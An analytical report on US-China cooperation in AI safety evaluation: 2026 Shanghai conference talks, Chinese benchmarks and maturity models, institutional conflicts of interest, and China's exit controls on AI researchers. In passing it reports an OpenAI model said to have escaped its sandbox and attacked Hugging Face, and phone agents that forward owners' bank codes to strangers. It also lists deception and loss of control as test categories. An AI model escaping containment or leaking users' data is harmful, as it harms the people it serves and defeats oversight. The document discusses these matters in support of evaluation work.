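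The guests included science officials from foreign embassies and members of WAIC delegations from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India. In its public account, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University doesn't name any of the Americans or say who sent them. A delegation to a trade exhibition can consist of officials, scholars or business people, so the Americans' attendance isn't evidence that CAISI, the US government's evaluator, took part.

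Andrew Yao, who helps lead CnAISDA, gave the opening talk and divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Evaluators in both countries already test for misuse and loss of control. Cognitive erosion, presumably the weakening of people's thinking as they rely on AI, is harder to test because it happens to the users. An evaluator would have to follow people for months and compare them with a similar group who used AI less.

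Yao then presented his Tsinghua team's work on benchmarks and automated evaluation. At the Seoul workshop 12 days earlier, Changyi Li of Fudan had shown one form of automated evaluation, in which software sets up the tests and marks the results. Automation is attractive because an agent may take thousands of steps in one task, and nobody has time to read thousands of records that long.

When dangerous behaviour is rare, an automated marker's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent behaves dangerously in 100 of 10,000 test runs. A marker that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless runs will flag 585 runs (90 + 495), of which only about 15% are dangerous. If the evaluators publish the raw count, the agent will seem to behave dangerously almost six times as often as it does. A second laboratory whose marker also catches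 90 but wrongly flags only 1% of harmless runs would report 189 cases for the same agent. To find out which count to believe, someone has to read samples of both the flagged and the unflagged runs.

Yao argued that isolation can't make AI safe, and that open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations build trust. This is good advice for automated evaluation, because if his team published its marker and some of its records, an American group could measure the marker's error rates itself. But Chris Meserole had pointed out in Shanghai two years earlier that developers may train their next model on a published test.

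Xue Lan then spoke on assessing countries' AI capabilities, Xu Wei of Tsinghua on safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory on the Safety Capability Maturity Model (SCMM). The discussion afterwards covered evaluation methods, mutual recognition of standards, and the purpose of AI safety institutes.

### The Safety Capability Maturity Model

The "model" in this name is a grading scheme, not an AI system. Maturity models became popular in software after Carnegie Mellon University developed one for the US Defense Department, which wanted to know which contractors could reliably deliver working programs. Assessors check whether an organisation has written procedures, whether staff follow them, and whether anyone measures the results. They then assign the organisation a level, often on a five-level scale.

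A maturity model for AI safety would presumably grade developers in a similar way. Assessors might ask who sees a dangerous test result, whether the company repeats its tests after each update, and whether anyone has the power to stop a release.

A maturity assessment can give a very different result from a test of the AI model itself. For example, one company might have a model that solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks, but nobody wrote down the test settings and nobody can delay a release. A second company's model might solve 45%, above the 40% yellow line that the Shanghai AI Laboratory used in 2025, but the company restricts access to the model, repeats the tests every month and has a named person who can withdraw it. The first company's model would look safer on the hacking test, while the second company would rank higher in a maturity assessment. A regulator would want both results,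 because a well-run company can still build something dangerous and a badly run one may have a much stronger model next year.

A maturity assessment suits evaluators from rival countries because an American company, for example, could describe how often it repeats its hacking tests without explaining how it drew out the model's most dangerous behavior. The Singapore Consensus had treated that information as too sensitive to share. The disadvantage is that companies can write procedures and ignore them.

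The SCMM may influence Chinese standards. TC260, the country's main standards body for AI safety, put "AI security capability maturity assessment" on its list of priorities for 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. "Security" here and "safety" in the SCMM probably both translate the Chinese word *anquan*. Zhou Bowen, who runs the laboratory where Xu Jia works, chairs TC260's new group on AI safety. That makes a connection likely, but neither TC260 nor the laboratory has announced one.

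### What CAICT tests and what it publishes

A benchmark from CAICT gives a better idea of what official Chinese testers now look for. Its first AI Safety Benchmark, which Wei Kai presented at WAIC in 2024, covered harmful content, resistance to attack, and safety in applications. Version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, adds three areas:

- frontier safety, which includes deception, loss of control, a model's awareness of itself, and misuse in dangerous fields
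- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport
- safety of agents and the platforms they run on

The list has grown much faster than the published results. In 2025 CAICT published results on only two subjects, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models, fewer than its 2024 plan had covered. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 again covered only part of the new benchmark, and AI Safety in China couldn't tell when CAICT would test the rest.

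The results for early 2026 covered agents that run on a phone or another personal device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. For example, an agent might refuse to write an insult but forward its owner's bank codes to a stranger. A tester who checked only what the agent wrote would rate it well.

*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, explains that developers register to take part and that CAICT publishes the results without company names. A company that expects to do badly can presumably stay away. The benchmark gives American evaluators good evidence that dangerous abilities are on the official list in China, but it doesn't yet show how dangerous any particular Chinese model is.

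### A network with two centres

In the report by Graylin and colleagues, Triolo says Beijing is putting together a network of laboratories, governance institutes, standards bodies and evaluators, much as it has done for semiconductors and quantum technology. Each member does a different part of the work. Triolo thinks foreign visitors may therefore have been asking the wrong question when they used to ask which institution was China's AI safety institute.

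Triolo sees a division of labour in which Shanghai institutions build the tools for testing and Beijing institutions decide which risks to test for and why. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, which covers hundreds of benchmarks and lets evaluators compare successive generations of models. At WAIC 2026 Zhou Bowen presented a single process that combines tests of ability, safety, agent behaviour and tool use, and continues throughout a model's life. In Beijing, the main institutions are Tsinghua's governance institute and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance under Zeng Yi.

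The division is real but looser than this suggests:

| Institution | City | Testing tools | Risk definitions and standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai | OpenCompass | 2025 risk framework, SCMM talk |
| Tsinghua University | Beijing | Yao's automated evaluation and benchmarks | Work on international evaluation standards |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Beijing | ForesightSafety Bench | Categories of extreme risk |
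| CAICT | Beijing | AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | Industry standards |
| BAAI | Beijing | FlagEval, FlagSafe | 2019 principles |

Four of the five have built testing tools in Beijing. Zeng's group, for example, has run its benchmark on more than 20 models and found weaknesses in most of the areas it covers. Triolo credits maturity models to Tsinghua, but a researcher from Shanghai presented one on 18 July. A foreign evaluator would do better to look up who built a test than to rely on the city.

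### A laboratory that builds models and judges them

Triolo's more serious doubt is about the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains large models, receives government support, does business and may also evaluate models from competing developers.

There is a good argument for letting model developers do the evaluating. To test a model properly, an evaluator may need saved versions from different stages of training and a record of what happens inside the network, and has to understand how later safety training changes other abilities. People who have trained a large model know what to examine. Triolo thinks outsiders who can only send questions through an online service can't easily acquire this knowledge.

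The argument against this is that the builder has an interest in the result. The laboratory's 2025 report avoided the most obvious form of this problem because none of the 18 models it covered was the laboratory's own, but readers therefore couldn't see how the laboratory's models would have done. The laboratory also drew the yellow lines after seeing the scores, which is riskier when the models tested include competitors', though nothing suggests that it favoured anyone.

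Zhou's new job strengthens the doubt. TC260 set up its AI safety group in March 2026 with Zhou as chair, so the head of a laboratory that builds and tests models now also leads the drafting of national standards for them. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber-emergency team, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre. This mix should limit any one laboratory's influence, but it doesn't make the process independent of the government.

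Triolo also finds little public evidence that the laboratory could require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. The situation in the United States is similar, and the two countries differ more in who does the testing than in whether anyone can require it. CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that a presidential order of June 2026 offers a voluntary route to early government access and expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

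At WAIC, Triolo told a panel that independent third-party evaluators were needed. Participants in a Brookings discussion on 23 July generally agreed that safety institutes alone weren't enough. In China, CAICT is closer to being an independent evaluator than the Shanghai AI Laboratory is, because CAICT doesn't compete with the developers. But it belongs to the ministry that promotes their industry.

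### Whether the talk of safety is serious

Some Americans think going to these meetings is worthwhile whatever the hosts intend. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe six days in Shanghai and Beijing that April, when they spoke at two forums about AI escaping human control. They had some of their most substantive conversations in hallways and over meals. They argue that staying away wouldn't reduce the risk and would leave Americans out while others build the frameworks. They named WAIC as the next chance to continue. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if some people on the Chinese side care about the same risks.

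Graylin came back from WAIC doubtful about that. He says Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as obeying rules they already find burdensome, not as research worth doing for its own sake. Because regulators still think mainly about information control, he expects proposals about runaway AI to fail, but he thinks proposals to stop criminals from using AI for cyberattacks or weapons have a better chance.

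His report is based on conversations, mostly with people he doesn't name, but the published evidence is consistent with a good part of it. CAICT lists loss of control in its benchmark but has mainly published results on more ordinary failures. Graylin also ranked what his Chinese contacts wanted from the United States. They asked most often for Washington to remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. His ranking also included access to Taiwanese chip manufacturing, joint investment and restraint in commercial competition, but not safety testing.

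Several of his contacts argued that if the US government really cared about safety, it would let China have more chips, because laboratories short of computing power will test less thoroughly. The premise is partly right. Noam Brown had shown in Seoul that the newest models keep scoring higher the longer they reason, so testing a strong model properly can take a lot of computing power. But a laboratory that gets more chips can easily use them to train a bigger model instead, and the people making this argument want the chips anyway. Their response to an offer of computing time reserved for joint tests would show how much of the argument is about safety.

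At the same conference, Triolo saw a major change of thinking since 2025. One leading safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Institutional changes are stronger evidence for Triolo's view. Within six months China had a broader official benchmark, a standards group devoted to AI safety and a new BAAI safety platform.

Later events also support his view. By September, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and about AI in biology, and the developer of the GLM models had released a new model in stages. In October the newsletter reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed its Kimi model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot's decision is harder to dismiss as a formality, because a company gives something up when it reduces a model's abilities.

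Graylin and Triolo may both be right, because they were describing different groups. Graylin was writing mostly about companies and regulators, while Triolo was looking at safety institutions, and Graylin accepts that some of these are paying more attention to loss of control. If companies do whatever the regulator asks, they will start testing for loss of control when it tells them to. An American evaluator might not care much why a Chinese company tests for deception, as long as it runs the test well. But the motive matters when a test gives an unwelcome result, because a company that only wants to comply has good reason not to investigate further.

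Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin is more cautious than Triolo about the leadership. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, Arcesati finds Xi's mention of loss of control new and interesting, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as safety researchers understand it. "Controllable" has long been a common word in Chinese AI policy and can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and secondary risks is one hint of a technical concern, because "inherent" could refer to flaws in the design of models.

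The day before the speech, an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal described human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgment and power in an age of AI. Yao's "cognitive erosion" seems close to this idea. His list of risks on 18 July may therefore have combined risks that foreign evaluators test for with concerns the party had just written about. A listener who noticed only the familiar risks would have overestimated the agreement.

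Arcesati's position looks the soundest given what was known in July. She suggests watching whether technical safety research speeds up or the government just increases its control over the industry. There were signs of both in the autumn. TC260 issued a third version of its safety framework in September, and Concordia AI was covering new export controls on AI by late October. None of this shows what Xi thinks about alignment, but evaluators don't necessarily need to know that. They can learn more from whether CAICT publishes results on deception.

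### Diplomacy, and what can work without trust

Another objection is that the conferences mainly serve Chinese foreign policy. The Carnegie Endowment judged in June 2025 that the government backed CnAISDA largely because it wanted to take part in global discussions. The day before WAIC 2026 opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, with no major Western democracy among the founders. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, calls it a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. Tanner and colleagues report that speakers at the Brookings discussion saw it as more about appearances than clear commitments.

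The charge is largely true of the conference as a whole. It applies less to the evening session on evaluation, since the Brookings speakers were criticising an intergovernmental body, not research meetings. Still, CnAISDA describes itself as "representing China", and one of the session's co-hosts, the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, belongs to the state's foreign-publicity group. The public account of the evening highlights the foreign delegations and includes no test results. CnAISDA probably wanted to be seen with American guests. It may also have wanted to compare benchmarks with them, since the session included a speaker on grading schemes, an odd choice for a purely ceremonial event.

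Graylin agrees with the sceptics about China's motives but thinks something useful can still follow. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules and signals to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships, even though they expected to remain enemies. At a WAIC session on cooperation over artificial general intelligence, speakers proposed something similar for AI. Countries would keep their own laws but share a list of incident types, a reporting form, thresholds for deciding which incidents are urgent, and test suites that both sides recognise.

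A break-in that Hugging Face disclosed that summer shows why a shared list would help. Triolo describes it as an OpenAI model escaping from its sandbox (an isolated testing environment) and attacking Hugging Face. One participant in the Brookings discussion described a breach by OpenAI researchers who were testing unreleased models. The first description makes the event a loss of control, while the second makes it sound like a human mistake. If participants in two American policy discussions can classify the same event so differently, a warning from Beijing to Washington could easily be misunderstood. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Asia Society report, adds that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, in its defence after an American model had refused to help.

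A shared form would settle some of this with plain questions about whether the model left the test environment, whether a person told it to, whether it reached anyone else's computers, and whether the public can download it. Two governments can agree on these questions even when relations between them are poor, and they give up very little if they do.

It is harder to know whether the answers are true. In 1972 each navy could see the other's ships, but nobody outside a laboratory can see that a model has left its sandbox unless it breaks into someone else's computers in the process. A common vocabulary therefore makes honest reports easier to understand but does little about a laboratory that reports nothing. Graylin's claim that such arrangements need no trust is right about drawing up the list but too optimistic about relying on it.

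Shared test suites work better, at least for open-weight models. If a Shanghai laboratory reports that a Chinese open-weight model solved 25% of a set of hacking tasks, an evaluator in Maryland can download the model and check the result by repeating the test. Evaluators in different countries already share some tools without a treaty. The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses Britain's free testing software, and according to AI Frontiers, its tests are converging with American and British ones. The method works less well for closed American models. It also depends on Chinese developers continuing to release the weights of their best models, and Concordia AI didn't think the new export controls would end that.

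Chinese institutions have made several offers to cooperate on testing. In March, Zhou asked TC260's new group to explore mutual recognition of test results. In July, at a UN-backed summit in Geneva, CAICT called on organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. Several people at WAIC told Graylin, without prompting, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

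Graylin thinks the larger obstacle is on the American side, where he sees no body able to carry out a technical arrangement of this kind and too little political support to sustain one. His Chinese contacts doubted that the US government would keep its word anyway. An agreement between two laboratories to run the same 40 tasks with the same message limit would avoid most of that problem, because neither government would have to sign it. The people running the tests would still have to meet and settle the details, and some of the Chinese participants would need permission to travel.

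## 2025 to December 2026: Chinese limits on leaving the country and the meetings that still took place

The Chinese government has for years restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg report. Engineers at private AI companies had more freedom. Some had to tell the authorities about their travel plans but didn't necessarily need permission. In 2025 and 2026, the government extended its controls to the private companies that build and test many of China's best models.

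### From advice to approval

The first reports of travel limits came in 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model had made the company famous. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned such trips. DeepSeek staff had also surrendered their passports, according to Particle.news' *China Broadens Travel Controls for Top AI Staff at Private Firms*, which doesn't specify who took them. Who took them matters legally, because an employer that keeps passports is enforcing its own policy, while an exit ban is a government order enforced by border officers.

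The best-known exit bans in the industry came in early 2026 and concerned an acquisition, not safety research. Meta had agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, for $2 billion. Chinese authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country while they investigated, and later demanded that Meta undo the purchase.

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported a broader policy, under which government agencies had begun telling some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed approval before any trip abroad (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reproduces the opening of the report). Officials were choosing people by how important they seemed to the country as well as by rank or employer. Bloomberg's sources didn't know how many people the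 policy covered or which jobs officials might add.

Four months later, on 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary, notes that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether the same rule covered every restricted person's family. The government planned to add more people over time. News sites in several countries repeated the story (for example, 정, 2026, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*), but they relied on Bloomberg's anonymous sources and so don't independently confirm it.

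### The published regulation

Between the two Bloomberg reports, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a regulation on entering and leaving the country. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. Much of it is about travel warnings, false applications and visa agents. Article 4 lists three grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving. They are summarised here from Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), which prints the Chinese text with a translation:

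| Ground | Who decides | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | The relevant State Council department, or the person's home province once an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after returning to China |
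| Breaking rules on export control, technology trade and the like in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry and other State Council departments | No limit given |

The third ground matters most to an AI evaluator, and it is the only one without a time limit. It applies only if the person has broken a rule and this may endanger industrial or technological security. *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, concludes that the authorities can't bar someone from leaving merely because of their job or employer.

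CISTEC (2026), a Japanese export-control organisation, reads the article more broadly, as a clear legal basis for exit bans even where nobody has broken a specific export rule. The article's text supports Song and Guan's narrower reading, at least on the third ground. But an older law already allows State Council departments to stop anyone whose departure they decide may endanger national security or interests, even without a violation, so an evaluator who has followed every export rule could still be barred from leaving.

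The regulation also requires the body that imposes a ban to inform the person in writing of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge it, unless doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A ban on a frontier AI researcher could easily fall under that exception.

Another article requires travellers to give true reasons for a trip and makes whoever writes an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy. This is simple for an ordinary conference, but the host of a closed meeting may have to put more in writing than it would like, because an official checking the letter can ask for supporting documents.

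### When a conversation exports technology

Whether the third ground could apply to an evaluator depends on what counts as exporting technology, which covers more than selling software. Separate rules on foreign investment, in force since 1 July 2026, make clear that sending technical staff abroad or arranging cross-border training can also transfer technology, according to *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Song and Guan advise companies to consider cloud storage, remote access, portable devices and even spoken conversation.

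Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou has built an automated system that finds security flaws and uses it to test a new model's hacking ability. Presenting the model's score at a workshop in Singapore would probably not count as an export. Explaining how the system finds flaws might, if the technology is on a control list. Giving an American colleague a login to the system would be riskier. The colleague's most useful questions would probably be about how the system finds flaws and about getting access to it.

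Most evaluation work may not be on any control list, and a publicly available paper is presumably safe to discuss. But an engineer who isn't sure will ask the company's lawyers, who have little reason to approve a talk they don't fully understand. Song and Guan recommend written records and clear limits on what staff may discuss abroad. A speaker with an approved list of topics can still give a good talk, but may have to decline questions outside it.

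### What rests on anonymous sources

The approval system that Bloomberg described does not appear in the regulation. Song and Guan write that the regulation creates no new general system of exit approval, and Article 4 doesn't mention relatives. The evidence for the approval system and its extension to families comes from anonymous sources. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment in May. Particle.news attributes the policy's purpose to "Beijing", but the syndicated article isn't based on an official statement.

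The reports are still believable. Bloomberg had several sources, the details are specific, and the Manus case shows that the authorities were willing to stop private-sector founders at the border. But the approvals began months before the September regulation, so the regulation was not their source.

The difference also affects what happens to a person who disobeys. Song and Guan, writing about public officials, explain that travelling without an employer's approval is generally an internal matter, and that border officers enforce only a formal ban from a competent authority. Such a ban applies even if the employer has approved the trip. If the same rules apply to private companies, an engineer who flies to Sydney without permission might get through the airport but face trouble at work afterwards. It is not clear which agency grants the approvals Bloomberg described, how long approval takes,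 or whether a refused applicant can appeal.

### China's reasons and the objections

In an official question-and-answer session carried by Zhitongcaijing (2026), officials said one reason for the new regulation was that people who had gone abroad had illegally transferred technology. They also cited gambling and telephone fraud. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* lists three reported fears behind the unpublished curbs: that travellers could reveal technical information, that American companies could acquire valuable technology, and that a foreign government could detain executives to gain leverage over China.

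The first of these resembles the American case for refusing visas to Chinese researchers, but the Chinese government also worries about losing the person. Manus had moved its whole business abroad, and an engineer who travels can be offered a job. Officials presumably became interested in families because someone whose spouse and children are in China is more likely to return.

Critics object mainly to how much discretion the authorities have. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that only actual cases would show outsiders how China uses the rules (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed Door Strategy* objects that controls once meant for officials and defendants now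 reach business people without any court involvement.

Global Times defended the regulation as a tidying-up of existing rules and accused foreign media of stirring up alarm. It is partly right, because the older law was already broad enough to stop almost anyone from leaving. But a ban with no end date, which the authorities don't always have to explain, is still a good reason for alarm.

*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail article, cites the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders for about 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025 and a tenfold rise in the use of such restrictions over five years. Courts imposed these bans, whereas ministries and other government bodies impose the ones in Article 4. The figure shows that exit bans are common in China, but it does not show how many AI researchers are under one.

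The Chinese government might care more about a practical objection. Bloomberg pointed out that the curbs could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff. A young researcher who hopes to work abroad now has a reason to leave before becoming important enough for the list.

### Which evaluators the limits reach

Nobody has published the list, so any account of who is on it is an estimate. Among evaluators, company engineers who test frontier models are the most likely to need approval. They often test unreleased versions to draw out a model's worst behaviour, and they may know as much about its weaknesses as the people who trained it. Some can still travel. Jiayu Shen of Alibaba spoke at the Seoul safety workshop on 6 July, six weeks after Bloomberg's report named the company. Shen may have had approval or not needed it.

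University researchers are subject to older limits, which haven't stopped the best-known ones from travelling abroad. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin went to London for the scientists' dialogue in 2026, and speakers from Tsinghua and Fudan were in Seoul. Less famous researchers may find it harder to travel, because their universities have less reason to argue for them.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's staff could be in a more awkward position than either group, because the laboratory builds models and has government support. Its evaluators are also the people foreign visitors most want to question about the yellow lines. No report has named the laboratory as subject to the new approvals.

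Independent groups should have the fewest problems. Concordia AI doesn't train frontier models, so its staff have fewer company secrets to protect. They do know how to run sensitive tests, though, because they ran the biological and chemical ones for the 2025 Shanghai report.

ThePrint's article doesn't name any safety researcher who missed a meeting because of the restrictions. The only people it identifies as barred from leaving are the Manus founders, whom it doesn't name. Outsiders would find it hard to spot a researcher kept from a meeting, because someone who can't get approval can tell the organisers they have a scheduling problem, which is safer than complaining about the government. The organisers will then find someone else.

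Counting Chinese participants won't reveal the effect of the exit limits either. Suppose a workshop in the United States invites 100 Chinese evaluators, 80 get permission to leave, and 70% of those get a visa in time, so 56 attend. If the organisers move the workshop to a country that admits everyone, 80 attend. But the 20 still missing were denied permission because officials consider them important. If they include eight of the ten people who test China's strongest models, the workshop gets 80% of its Chinese guests but only two of the ten whom American evaluators most wanted to meet.

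### The companies that declined a meeting

In July 2026 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, the first trip of its kind in seven years. They met officials, think-tank experts, diplomats and business representatives, but some of China's leading technology companies refused to see them. Exit restrictions don't explain this, since the meetings would have been in China. Mike Kuiken, the vice-chairman, called the companies' refusal "itself a data point", according to Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*.

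The companies' staff did not need permission to leave the country, because the Americans had come to them. But their employers may have needed political cover to accept the meeting, and they had commercial reasons to refuse. The commission writes an annual report on China's military, economic and technological development, which Congress can use to justify new restrictions. The visit also came as the United States was accusing Moonshot AI of misusing Anthropic's models.

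Razdan's analysts saw the refusals as part of an increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. Two other events that month fit this view. CnAISDA welcomed members of an American delegation to its evening session on evaluation in Shanghai, and Alibaba had a speaker in Seoul. Chinese institutions seem more willing to talk when the subject is testing and the listeners are other researchers. The commission wasn't there to discuss test methods, so its experience is weak evidence of how they would have received an evaluator from METR.

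### Concordia AI's visit to the United States

In autumn 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Chinese group, travelled to the United States. In October it visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington, spoke at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and took part in events around the United Nations General Assembly. Politico first reported the trip on 18 November, and *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised the story the same day.

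Brian Tse, the organisation's chief executive, and Kwan Yee Ng, who runs its international work, told Politico that they had discussed Chinese research, safety concerns, and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of increasingly powerful systems. According to Ng, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

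Maxwell's summary doesn't include an answer to either question. Concordia AI couldn't have given a binding answer to the first, since it doesn't speak for the government or control any company that would have to slow down. It was much better placed to answer the second, because it writes risk frameworks with Chinese developers and sees what they are willing to sign.

The questions are connected to evaluation, though they sound like diplomacy. If two countries agreed to slow down AI development, each would want a way to tell whether the other's models were still improving quickly. Released models are easy to test, but unreleased ones are hard because a laboratory that wanted to cheat would not disclose them.

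The visit shows that a Beijing organisation could still send delegates to a leading American laboratory a few weeks after the exit regulation took effect, and that the United States would admit them. It is weaker evidence about the restrictions than it looks, because the exit rules apply to Chinese citizens and Maxwell doesn't give the delegates' nationalities. The delegates also worked for the kind of organisation least likely to be on the list, so the presence of a DeepSeek engineer would have been much stronger evidence.

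OpenAI took part in the visit, although the large American laboratories had barely appeared in the public record of the Shanghai conferences. Google DeepMind has also joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted, according to Politico. Anthropic didn't respond to Politico's questions. A laboratory that won't send its engineers to China may still be willing to listen to a Chinese visitor in its own office, where it controls what the visitor sees.

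### Substitutes for meeting in person

Evaluators who can't travel to each other have three main alternatives:

| | Video call | Meeting in a third country | Intermediary visits for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a US visa | No | No | Yes, if the meeting is in the US |
| Needs Chinese approval to travel | No | Yes, for people on the list | Perhaps for the intermediary |
| Chinese technology-export rules apply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
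| Evaluators can inspect a test together | Partly, by sharing a screen | Yes | Only if the intermediary runs the test |
| Unpublished results | Risky | Possible, within each side's rules | Only what the laboratory lets it share |

Presenting a finished paper by video is cheap and works well, but the exceptions that NeurIPS workshops and ICML make for remote talks don't clearly cover a researcher whose own government refused permission to travel. Given Song and Guan's warning about remote access, export rules may still apply to a video call even though nobody crosses a border. People are also more careful about what they say on a call that someone could record.

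Video calls are worse than meeting in person for finding out why two tests disagree. Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai and one in Boston run the same hacking tasks on the same open-weight model and get scores of 22% and 37%. Two evaluators reading the transcripts together might notice within an hour that the Shanghai test machine lacked a common program, so the model wasted its first ten commands trying to install it. By email, each would first have to guess which transcripts the other needed. They would probably find the cause eventually, but only if both thought the difference was worth a few weeks of work.

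Third countries have hosted these meetings the longest. In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva to discuss AI safety. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, and Google DeepMind was briefed but didn't take part, according to DailyAI's summary of a Financial Times report. The talks became public only in January 2024, which shows that a neutral city can offer privacy as well as easier visas.

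The big Chinese companies were absent from Geneva before the restrictions of 2025 and 2026 began, so the restrictions did not cause their absence. In May 2026, people from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei took part in the second Singapore conference, although officials had already begun restricting some travel. Meeting in Singapore or Geneva avoids the American visa problem, but a Chinese engineer who needs approval for every foreign trip must still get it. Officials may be more willing to approve a trip to Singapore than one to San Francisco.

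An intermediary such as Concordia AI can travel when the engineers can't, share information in private briefings that a company would never put in a press release, and take questions back to China. If an OpenAI engineer asks why a Chinese laboratory chose a limit of 30 messages, Concordia AI may know the answer, since it worked on the Shanghai report. But if the question is about an unpublished test at Moonshot or DeepSeek that it hasn't seen, it will have to ask the company, which may not reply.

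Another drawback of relying on one intermediary is that American researchers will learn about Chinese safety work mainly through the interests and contacts of a few people in Beijing. Concordia AI's newsletter is often critical, which is reassuring, but the organization also needs good relations with the institutions it writes about. A second or third group making the same trips would help American listeners notice what the first had left out.

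China would also lose something if its senior researchers stopped travelling. The Carnegie Endowment says the presence of prominent Chinese AI figures at international forums, such as Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, helped make safety a legitimate policy concern in China. It says the same of a public statement on extinction risk, which scientists could sign without travelling. Intermediaries and video calls can convey information about tests, but they probably do less to persuade officials that a subject is important.

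Shared tests avoid much of this problem for open-weight models. The problem remains for the results a laboratory is least willing to share, such as evidence that an unreleased model can carry out a serious cyberattack. An intermediary could pass on a warning that such evidence exists, but a foreign evaluator would need to question the engineer who ran the test to judge whether the warning is right. That engineer is among the people most likely to need permission to leave China.
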